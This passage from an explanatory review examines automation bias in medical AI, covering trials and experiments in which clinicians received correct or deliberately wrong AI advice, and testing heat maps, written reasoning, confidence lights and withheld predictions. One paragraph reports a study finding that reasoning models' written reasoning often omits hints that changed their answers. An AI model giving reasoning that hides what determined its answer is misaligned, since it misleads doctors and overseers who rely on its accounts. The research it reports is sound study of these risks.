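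Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. But the AI's second opinion was less independent than it appeared. Although the researchers had told the model to analyse the case before considering the clinician's answer, in a sample of 29 cases its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in matched cases where the AI had gone first. A clinician who takes such agreement as confirmation may only be seeing her own opinion repeated. Nearly all the participants said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence.

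All three trials used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Bokov and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the best second opinions of the eight models they compared, but they did not test whether physicians make better decisions with it.

### Twenty operators and five patients

In the Swedish trial, radiographers took standard views, which the AI then analysed. An ultrasound operator has more influence over the AI's input because she chooses the angle, the pressure on the skin and the image to analyse. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with S-Detect, a program that assesses lumps in the thyroid gland. The operators' decisions about who needed a biopsy were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's advice and 69.2% after.

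S-Detect's accuracy ranged from 40% (two of five patients) to 100%, depending on who held the probe. Five patients are too few to establish its accuracy in general, but every operator scanned the same five, so the variation must have come from the scanning. Testing the program on images that experts had already selected would have missed this source of distribution shift.

### When two are better than the better one

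*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combining the two tended to lead to losses on decision tasks and showed more promise on tasks that involved creating something.

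An invented example shows why it is hard to improve on a more accurate AI. A doctor answers 75% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI answers 90% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 300 questions, and the AI is right on 225 of them. Always following the AI would resolve 75% of the disagreements correctly, so the doctor must do better than that for the pair to beat the AI alone. If she resolves 70% correctly, the pair scores 88.5%, and if she resolves 80% correctly, it scores 91.5%. Appropriate reliance depends on her having some way to tell which answers are wrong.

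Newer reviews have not overturned this result. Peng Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 clinical studies and concluded that AI can improve clinicians' performance, according to an abstract relayed in a forum post, HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025). Bokov and colleagues cite two meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with language models did better on average than clinicians alone for several kinds of diagnosis. The effects varied widely, and journals' preference for positive results may have inflated them. Outperforming clinicians alone is also a lower bar than outperforming whichever is better, clinicians alone or AI alone.

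The lower bar is often the relevant one for a hospital deciding whether to adopt a tool, because the hospital is choosing between current practice and current practice with AI, which is the comparison MASAI made. The higher bar matters when someone proposes removing the person, or keeping her as a safeguard against the AI's mistakes.

### Reliability, readable models and understanding

These results bear on a dispute over whether demonstrated reliability is enough to justify trusting an opaque system. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that it can be. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and plausible theories about how treatments work have often misled doctors. He wanted developers to prove accuracy for a specific use and doctors to keep to that use. MASAI is the kind of evidence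 he asked for. The comparison with drugs is imperfect because aspirin is the same chemical in every hospital, while Transpara has changed versions and S-Detect's input changed with each operator. London's position would gain support if opaque systems repeated MASAI's gains in other countries and routine checks caught any decline early. It would lose support if such systems passed trials and then failed in their approved use because of changes nobody had thought to check for.

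In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for models whose reasoning people can read. She objects to adding a second program to explain an opaque model, because the explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead. She also disputes that readable models are necessarily less accurate. One that she describes predicts rearrest from a few rules about age, sex and previous offences, and does about as well as a widely used commercial score. Readable models would also let a doctor see a rule such as "marker means pneumonia" and reject it immediately.

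Readable rules would not remove every fault. A simple formula for the cost of care would still have disadvantaged Black patients, because the error was using cost to represent need. The best evidence for Rudin's case for readable models would be a trial comparing a readable model with an equally accurate unreadable one, in which people caught more errors with the readable model. If readable models kept missing cancers that Transpara finds, insisting on them would harm patients.

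Mitchell thinks a system without humanlike understanding may fail unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. MASAI hardly tests this, because failures in rare cases would barely change its overall result. If 1% of the women had some unusual condition and the program caused radiologists to miss every cancer in that group, they would miss about three of the 338 cancers, and the gain in detection would fall only from 29% to 27%. Failures concentrated in rare cases that people handle well would support her view, while evidence against it would be systems matching people on a large collection of such cases, gathered without regard to how the AI performs on them.

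London and Mitchell could both accept Transpara in the clinics that took part in the trial. They would disagree more about a hospital that buys new mammography machines. Under London's argument, the hospital should test the program again on those machines. Mitchell's argument about the long tail implies that nobody will have thought to test some of the changes that matter.

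## Experiments in which people were given wrong AI advice

A trial like MASAI measures the combined effect of good and bad advice, so it can't show what happens to patients for whom the AI is wrong. To study that, researchers choose cases whose true answer they know, such as mammograms followed by a biopsy. Professionals judge these cases with advice that comes from an AI, or that they believe comes from one, and the researchers make sure some of it is false. Ideally, the same people also judge the cases without advice, so the researchers can measure how much harm the false advice did.

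Psychologists first described automation bias in aircraft cockpits. They distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on a false recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

### Twelve wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known of these experiments. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps decide what care a woman needs next. An AI appeared to suggest a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

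The table shows the percentage of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

| Experience | Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3 | 24.8 |
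| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3 | 45.5 |

When the suggestion was wrong, an inexperienced radiologist got about 2 of the 12 mammograms right, and a very experienced one got 5 or 6. The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average. They were also less swayed by suggestions that were too high, averaging 1.2 on the study's measure of this bias, compared with 4.0 for the inexperienced group.

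This is strong evidence that radiologists can be misled, but the size of the drop is a poor guide to what happens in ordinary clinics. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the test mammograms, far more often than Sánchez would expect of a system in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. Choosing the wrong category also does not always mean missing a cancer, since some neighbouring categories lead to the same care.

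The radiologists also never read the mammograms without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The 60-point gap for the inexperienced group therefore combines the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. For example, if that group would have scored 60% without AI, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40.

Whether an AI like this would do more harm than good depends on how often it is wrong. Over all 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists averaged about 62%. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and they had reacted the same way, they would have averaged about 77%. A radiologist who scores 70% alone would therefore do worse with the first AI but better with the second, even though she is equally easy to mislead with either. She might also follow the second one more readily, because she would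 rarely see it make a mistake.

### Cancers that the program missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used real mistakes made by a commercial program and compared each reader's judgments with and without it. Ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases alone and judged them again with the program six weeks later. The researchers had chosen cases that were hard for the program, which missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 cases without cancer.

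Readers working alone found a median of 71% of the 14 cancers that the program missed, or about ten. With the program, they found a median of 39%, or five or six.

By contrast, when the program wrongly marked something, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the women, up from 21% when they read alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the program showed three marks. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when reading alone, but only two did so with the program. The highest score on the marks was 35 out of 100, so the readers may have found them reassuring.

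Another possible explanation is that readers simply recalled fewer women in the second round, which would lead them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The experiment can't rule this out because everyone read without the program first. The eye-tracking results are some evidence against it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers' gaze changed only in cases where the program was wrong, but the change was small. On the missed cancers, they paused on 0.44 points per second with the program and 0.47 without it.

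These results don't contradict MASAI. Even if the radiologists in that trial overlooked some cancers because the program had given them low scores, screening with AI still found more cancers overall.

### Students, trainees and experts

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, tested people with a network they had trained to find abnormalities in X-rays of the shoulder, arm and hand. The network did well on held-out images from the same collection as its training images, but it was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. A program that called every examination normal would have scored the same. In one case, the network missed an abnormality with 99.3% confidence.

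The participants were 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays, and 54 students. Each judged up to three examinations alone, then saw a heat map, and then the network's diagnosis and confidence score. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after all this feedback.

| Group | Network right, before | Network right, after | Network wrong, before | Network wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
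| Students | 44.3 | 57.3 | 59.0 | 49.4 |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5 | 65.2 | 68.6 | 64.3 |

The falls when the network was wrong were much smaller than in the mammogram experiment, perhaps because the participants had already committed to an answer. They could also be due to chance, since the change was statistically significant only when the network was right. The conditions were also poor, as 40 of the 94 participants used a mobile phone.

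Both groups' trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5, although nobody told them which diagnoses were wrong. People may be able to sense that an AI is unreliable when it fails on nearly half the cases, but they might not notice if it failed on only one in fifty.

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference between trainees and fully trained clinicians. Their program underlines descriptions of behaviour in a child's records and suggests whether the child has autism. When it was wrong, trainees made no correct diagnoses, while fully trained clinicians got two-thirds right. The percentages imply that this comparison rests on only ten decisions, so it is only weak evidence. Participants were highly confident both when the program was right and when it was wrong.

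Most of this evidence suggests that expertise gives some protection, but skilled people also have more to lose. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes a study of older software that marked suspicious areas on medical images. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling sick from healthy patients, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. Software that is better than a weak reader helps her, but it may lead a strong reader to miss something she would have found alone.

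### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Teaching people about AI might protect them from its errors where experience doesn't fully do so. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which *NEJM AI* later published. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the suggestions unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

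Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which suggestions. The group with unchanged suggestions averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the group with unchanged suggestions and 76.1% of the time in the group with planted errors.

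The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points. Using the suggestions was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted them.

The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone in it had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the difference may come from good suggestions improving the first group's answers rather than from planted errors worsening the second group's.

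### Wrong advice from any source

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that its result resembles the effect that any wrong information has on a diagnosis. If they are right, the trial shows that physicians use the information they are given, but not that they trust AI too much.

Roy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some of the physicians that it came from an AI. Wrong advice made the physicians less accurate, and the stated source made little difference. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites a study of Maryland courts in which people, not an AI, had miscalculated recommended sentences. Judges tended to follow recommendations for violent offences that were mistakenly low, but to discount those that were mistakenly high.

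Following wrong advice can be reasonable. In the earlier example of a doctor who is right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time, the AI is right in three-quarters of their disagreements. If the doctor knows nothing else about the case, she should follow the AI, even though it will be wrong in the other quarter. An experimenter who looked only at the cases where the AI was wrong would see a doctor who always follows wrong advice.

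An experiment demonstrates automation bias only if it shows that people had better information and didn't use it. Taib's experiment comes closest, because the same readers had found most of the missed cancers without the AI's help. Dratsch's and Qazi's results fit both explanations.

Gaube's experiment supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu on the effect of a single piece of advice, but it tested only the label. Repeated contact with an AI may have a different effect. Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that interacting with a biased AI can amplify people's own biases more than interacting with other people does. An AI's mistakes can also spread further. A mistaken colleague misleads the people who ask her, whereas one model can give the same wrong answer in hundreds of hospitals, and a second doctor who uses the same software is not an independent check.

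### Checking an AI's figures

Professionals are expensive to recruit, so experiments with them are small. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people online for a simpler task in *Bias in the Loop*, a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure, and said whether the figure was correct. An AI had supposedly extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them all. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

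Half the participants, chosen at random, had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to reject it. Having to type made people reject fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others). Some participants, also chosen at random, were offered a bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth, but this made no meaningful difference.

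The third test was whether first impressions matter. The first three figures were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the rest, which had no clear effect on how people judged the remaining seven. Dratsch's ten initial correct suggestions may have done less to win the radiologists' trust than intended, though ten suggestions may have more effect than three, and reading mammograms is a very different task.

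The type of error mattered much more. People caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. When recognising the error required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission, they caught 31%. They spent about 55 seconds on each figure, whether it was wrong or correct.

People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. Fewer than half the participants answered the questions about their attitudes. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ from the other participants in other ways.

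Experiments on online workers may exaggerate the problem, because these workers are paid by the task and have no stake in the answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in. Where experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. The mammogram experiments are exceptions, since their readers knew the task well and still showed the bias, though they had no real patients to protect.

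### When call workers overrode wrong scores

The best contrary evidence comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones the county to report that a child may be at risk, a call worker decides whether to open an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave these workers a tool that scores, from 1 to 20, how likely the child is to be taken from home or to be the subject of another call. If the score for removal is 18 or higher, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

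The county later discovered that some of the tool's database queries had wrongly returned zero, so a family's past contact with child welfare services could count as no contact. The researchers recalculated the correct scores. Most of the displayed scores were equal or close to them, but some were far enough off to change whether an investigation was mandatory.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when it showed a wrong score, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers' decisions had changed markedly after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it.

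The call workers had evidence that the fault did not affect. They heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still contained the correct history. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) attributes their better decisions partly to this access. A worker who saw a low score for a family with several earlier investigations could notice the mismatch. Dratsch's radiologists had to judge the same image that the AI had supposedly read, with no second source to check it against.

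The county also presented the score to workers as one factor among several and did not expect them to follow it every time. The workers' decisions affected real children, and the county had made such decisions without a score until 2016. The study can't show which of these differences mattered most, because nobody varied them separately.

The kind of task might also matter, but researchers disagree about how. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people have mostly over-trusted automation when diagnosing something that is already true, and distrusted it when forecasting what someone will do. The 2025 survey suggests instead that forecasting can increase automation bias because it is harder.

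The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the workers noticed the fault. If they judged each family mainly from the call and the records, their decisions would match the correct score better than the wrong one anyway. The result also concerns a fault in the tool's inputs, not a bias in the data it learned from. If neighbours and teachers reported poor families more readily than rich ones, the poor families' records would show more past calls and the tool would give them higher scores. A worker who checked a score against the records would then find that they agreed.

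### Why a consistent bias is hard to see

In most of these experiments, the planted mistakes were unrelated to one another, although Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians a deliberately biased model and a 2026 trial tested a warning signal. A bias consistently in one direction is harder for users to notice than scattered mistakes of the same size.

A biased answer usually looks plausible, whereas a scattered error can look absurd on its own, like a typing mistake. With the care-management score that predicted cost, no doctor would have been surprised that a patient with four chronic illnesses fell just below the cut-off. The score was unfair only in comparison with equally ill patients, and a doctor who sees one patient at a time doesn't make that comparison. Recognising the mistake also meant understanding that cost is not need, which makes it more like the errors that Beck's participants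 caught 31% of the time than the ones they caught 82% of the time.

Even a careful doctor may see too few cases to notice that a model makes more errors in one group of patients. Suppose a model misses a disease in 10% of sick patients generally but in 30% of those from one group, and a doctor sees ten sick patients from that group in a year. On average, the model will miss three of them instead of one. But even if the model missed only 10% of that group, about one doctor in 14 would see three or more misses by chance. In a health system with 1,000 such patients, the model would miss about 300 instead of 100, a difference too large to be due to chance.

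This assumes she learns about every miss. A patient whose cancer was overlooked may go to another hospital two years later, and a recruiter never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. When the outcome is unknown, an error feels the same as a correct decision. Sánchez similarly says that clinicians dealt with the first Epic sepsis model's alerts one patient at a time and could not judge how well the model worked across the hospital.

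When people do learn the outcomes, a consistent bias should be easier to catch than scattered errors, because the same mistake recurs. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which people relied less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake.

Hall quotes an editorial on Taib's experiment in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a reliable system may overlook a change after a software update. Clauser therefore recommends regular local testing.

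### Bias that people keep

People may keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023) asked volunteers to classify images in a simulated medical task, some of them with help from an AI that made consistent errors. In all three experiments, the volunteers who had used the AI made the same kind of errors when they later did the task without it. These were short laboratory tasks, though, and it isn't known how long the effect lasts or whether it would occur in doctors who already know the disease well.

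If doctors do pick up the bias of an AI system in practice, switching the system off would not immediately remove the bias. The bias would also be harder to detect, because a hospital that compared the model with its own doctors would find that they agreed.

Beck and colleagues point out that people who review an AI's suggestions often produce the labels for training the next model, so any errors they accept become part of its training data. They cite research that found people's mistakes are more systematic when they correct a machine's suggestions than when they label from scratch. Developers often check labels by measuring how often two people agree, but two people who saw the same wrong suggestion may agree because of it. For an independent check, developers need some labels from people who never saw the suggestions.

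## What helps people notice that the AI is wrong

An obvious way to help people notice wrong advice is to show them how the AI reached it. Many medical image programs do this with a heat map, and language models can write out their reasoning. Developers can also show how far to trust each answer, withhold doubtful answers, or ask people to make their own decision before they see the AI's advice.

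### Heat maps and a biased model

The simplest heat map shows how sensitive the model's raw score is to each pixel. If making a pixel slightly brighter would change the score for pneumonia a lot, the map colours that pixel strongly. The computer finds the sensitivity of every pixel at once, using the same kind of backward calculation that adjusts the weights in training. The maps tend to be speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the picture and averages their maps.

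A heat map shows which parts of an image affect the model's output, but not which features in those parts matter. Colour over a lung could mean that the model is responding to a sign of disease or to the brightness of that scanner's images. In the two-hospital example, a map of an X-ray from Hospital A should highlight the marker, and a doctor might realise that something is wrong. At Hospital B, the model relies on the marker's absence, so even if the map highlights the empty corner, the doctor has nothing there to recognise.

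*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers deliberately biased by age, weight or image processing. One biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives these percentages of correct diagnoses.

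| Advice | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | – |
| Standard model | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7 | 63.9 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Heat maps recovered only 2.2 points, and that gain could be due to chance. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes maps that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit from such a map, a clinician would have to notice that it highlighted bone, know that bone density falls with age, and conclude that the model was using age to predict pneumonia.

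If these effects carried over to a hospital, the AI without heat maps would do more harm than good once about a fifth of its predictions were biased in this way. With heat maps, that point would come at about a third. The second figure is rougher because the benefit of the maps is uncertain.

Heat maps may add little even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% when a SmoothGrad heat map was added to the answer. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The reviewers judged only eight of their studies (15.7%) to have a low risk of bias, so the enthusiasm for such maps rests largely on weak evidence.

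### False cues that nobody suspects

A developer has more time than a doctor to study a model's explanations, and could use them to find a false cue before anyone relies on the model. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this by planting cues in images. In one version, they pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray from a child who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to judge bone age. In others, they added stripes or blurred the background. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

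A network counted as faulty if adding the cue to other pictures switched its answer to the linked category more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time. Each heat map was scored on its similarity to an ideal map that coloured only the cue, with 1 meaning identical. For the hand X-rays, the faulty network's maps of tagged pictures scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. Someone who already suspected the tag would probably have seen it highlighted.

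But the maps also highlighted the tag when the network was sound, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. For the dogs, scores barely differed between the sound network (0.73 to 0.81) and the faulty one (0.71 to 0.88). So a highlighted tag does not prove that a model relies on the tag. A developer still has to change the tag and see whether the answer changes, as DeGrave's team did with the COVID-19 X-rays.

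No method reliably revealed the blurred background. Mitchell's student noticed a blurry background by examining his network's responses, but these results suggest that others shouldn't count on doing the same.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training pictures that had most influenced an answer, and others saw a concept score, which measures how much a named feature, such as a tag, pushes the network towards an answer. The researchers warned some participants that the model might rely on a false cue. The table shows the median rating from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

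| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept score | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered people's rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, so they became more doubtful but did not reject it. Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the model. A concept score requires someone to name the feature in advance, so it can only help check a problem that someone already suspects.

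*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a way to measure how well different kinds of explanation reveal an unknown false cue, and argues that some may do so effectively. Both claims could be true, because an explanation may contain enough information to expose a fault even if people can't see the fault from it.

### Explanations that people can check

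Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps a decision-maker only as far as it lets her check whether the answer is right, which is different from knowing how the model reached it. If an AI extracts a greenhouse-gas figure from a company report and highlights the sentence it came from, a reader can check the figure against that sentence in a few seconds without knowing anything about the network.

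This would probably have helped Beck's online participants catch figures taken from the wrong year. It would have helped less with the errors they missed most often, because catching those required knowing the rules for what counts as an emission. Some answers also can't be checked when they are given. A radiologist can look again at a suspected fracture that a program has outlined, but no one can yet check a prediction that a patient will develop sepsis tomorrow or that a defendant will miss a court date.

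Another option is to show how the case would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. For example, an altered X-ray missing only the corner marker would immediately show that the two-hospital model relied on that marker. The imaging review describes an experiment with 118 people in which altered images of this kind scored higher than two types of heat map on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants weren't medical experts, and greater trust is a benefit only if the AI is reliable.

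*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should stop trying to win users' trust with after-the-fact explanations. It proposes that qualified experts instead test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify how well it performs. MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, shows what such testing can achieve, but a doctor can't use such testing to determine whether a particular answer is wrong.

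### Reasoning written by language models

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, which a doctor can compare with what she knows. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a scan and a short description. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's answers, including its mistakes, as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

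| Format | GPT-4 alone, % right | Radiologists' gain over no AI, points (95% CI) | Wrong diagnoses followed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75 | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6 |
| Ranked list of five | 65 (first choice) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80 | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4 |

The last column covers cases where both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. The ranked list did badly in these cases, perhaps because seeing five possible diagnoses discourages a doctor from thinking of a sixth.

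Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results. The researchers conclude that it helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but the figures don't support that explanation well. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare answer. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was also right and 94.0% of the time if the reasoning was wrong, so flaws in the reasoning don't seem to have made them less likely to follow it.

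Part of the gain came from GPT-4 getting one more case right when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a single diagnosis. The radiologists were also somewhat more willing to accept its correct answers. The reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. Written reasoning may therefore be useful, but this experiment provides little evidence that it protects against errors.

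An AI's stated reasoning may also leave out what determined its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Newer models may leave out such influences less often, but a doctor reading a fluent medical argument would have no way to tell that a cue missing from it had produced the diagnosis.

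### A traffic light from three models

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), describes a trial of a warning signal by the team that had earlier tested physicians with 20 hours of AI training. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a rating and a coloured light for each piece of advice.

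Under the plan registered with ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the advice, and the computer averages the ratings to set the color of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Suppose the usual accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 100%, 95% and 60% average 85%, so the light is red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 75% average about 92%, so the light is orange even though one model gave a much lower rating.

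Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). If the signals made no difference in the three cases with correct advice, the gain in the other three was about 15 points. This is the best direct evidence that a display can help people resist wrong advice from a language model. But the confidence interval is wide, and because physicians saw the benchmark figure and the light together, it is unclear which one helped.

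A red light was also more likely to be justified in the trial than it would be in a clinic, because half the trial's advice was wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice. In 100 cases like those in the trial, it would turn red 45 times, and 40 of those warnings would be justified. If only 5% of the advice were wrong, it would turn red 13 or 14 times, and only four of those warnings would be justified. Physicians who see more than two false warnings for every real one may learn to ignore the light.

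A more serious problem is that the three models could make the same mistake. The researchers had planted the errors, so none of the rating models had made them. When ChatGPT makes the mistake itself, GPT-5.1 is judging its own work, and the other two models may have learned the same mistake from similar text. If each model has a 20% chance of fully endorsing a wrong answer, all three will endorse it 0.8% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but 20% of the time if they always err together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

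Agreement between models can be worthless if they share the same dataset bias. Three models trained to predict the cost of care would all underestimate the needs of patients with poor access to it. A useful second opinion has to come from a source without that bias, such as a model trained on different labels, a laboratory test or a person who hasn't seen the AI's advice.

### Withholding doubtful answers

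A program can hide a doubtful answer instead of colouring it red. Developers often assume that a clinician who gets no advice will do as well as she would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each decided on treatment for nine patients with acute respiratory failure, the first three without AI and the next six with it. In the AI cases, 125 clinicians saw every prediction. For the other 134, the program hid the wrong predictions and displayed a message that it "defers to you".

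On decisions where the program's predictions were mostly wrong, clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time. Seeing the wrong predictions lowered this to 50%. Hiding them reversed part of the drop, but clinicians then left more patients without a treatment they needed than when working alone. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice. When the program showed no prediction about pneumonia, some may have assumed that the patient didn't have it, although all had confirmed that a missing prediction didn't mean this. Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could also have contributed.

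In acute respiratory failure, failing to treat may be more dangerous than treating unnecessarily, so overall accuracy could make this design look safer than it is. The test also favored the program because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They included a few correct predictions, so that about 11% of the hidden ones were right. A real program would have to rely on something like its own confidence, which stays high when a shortcut fails.

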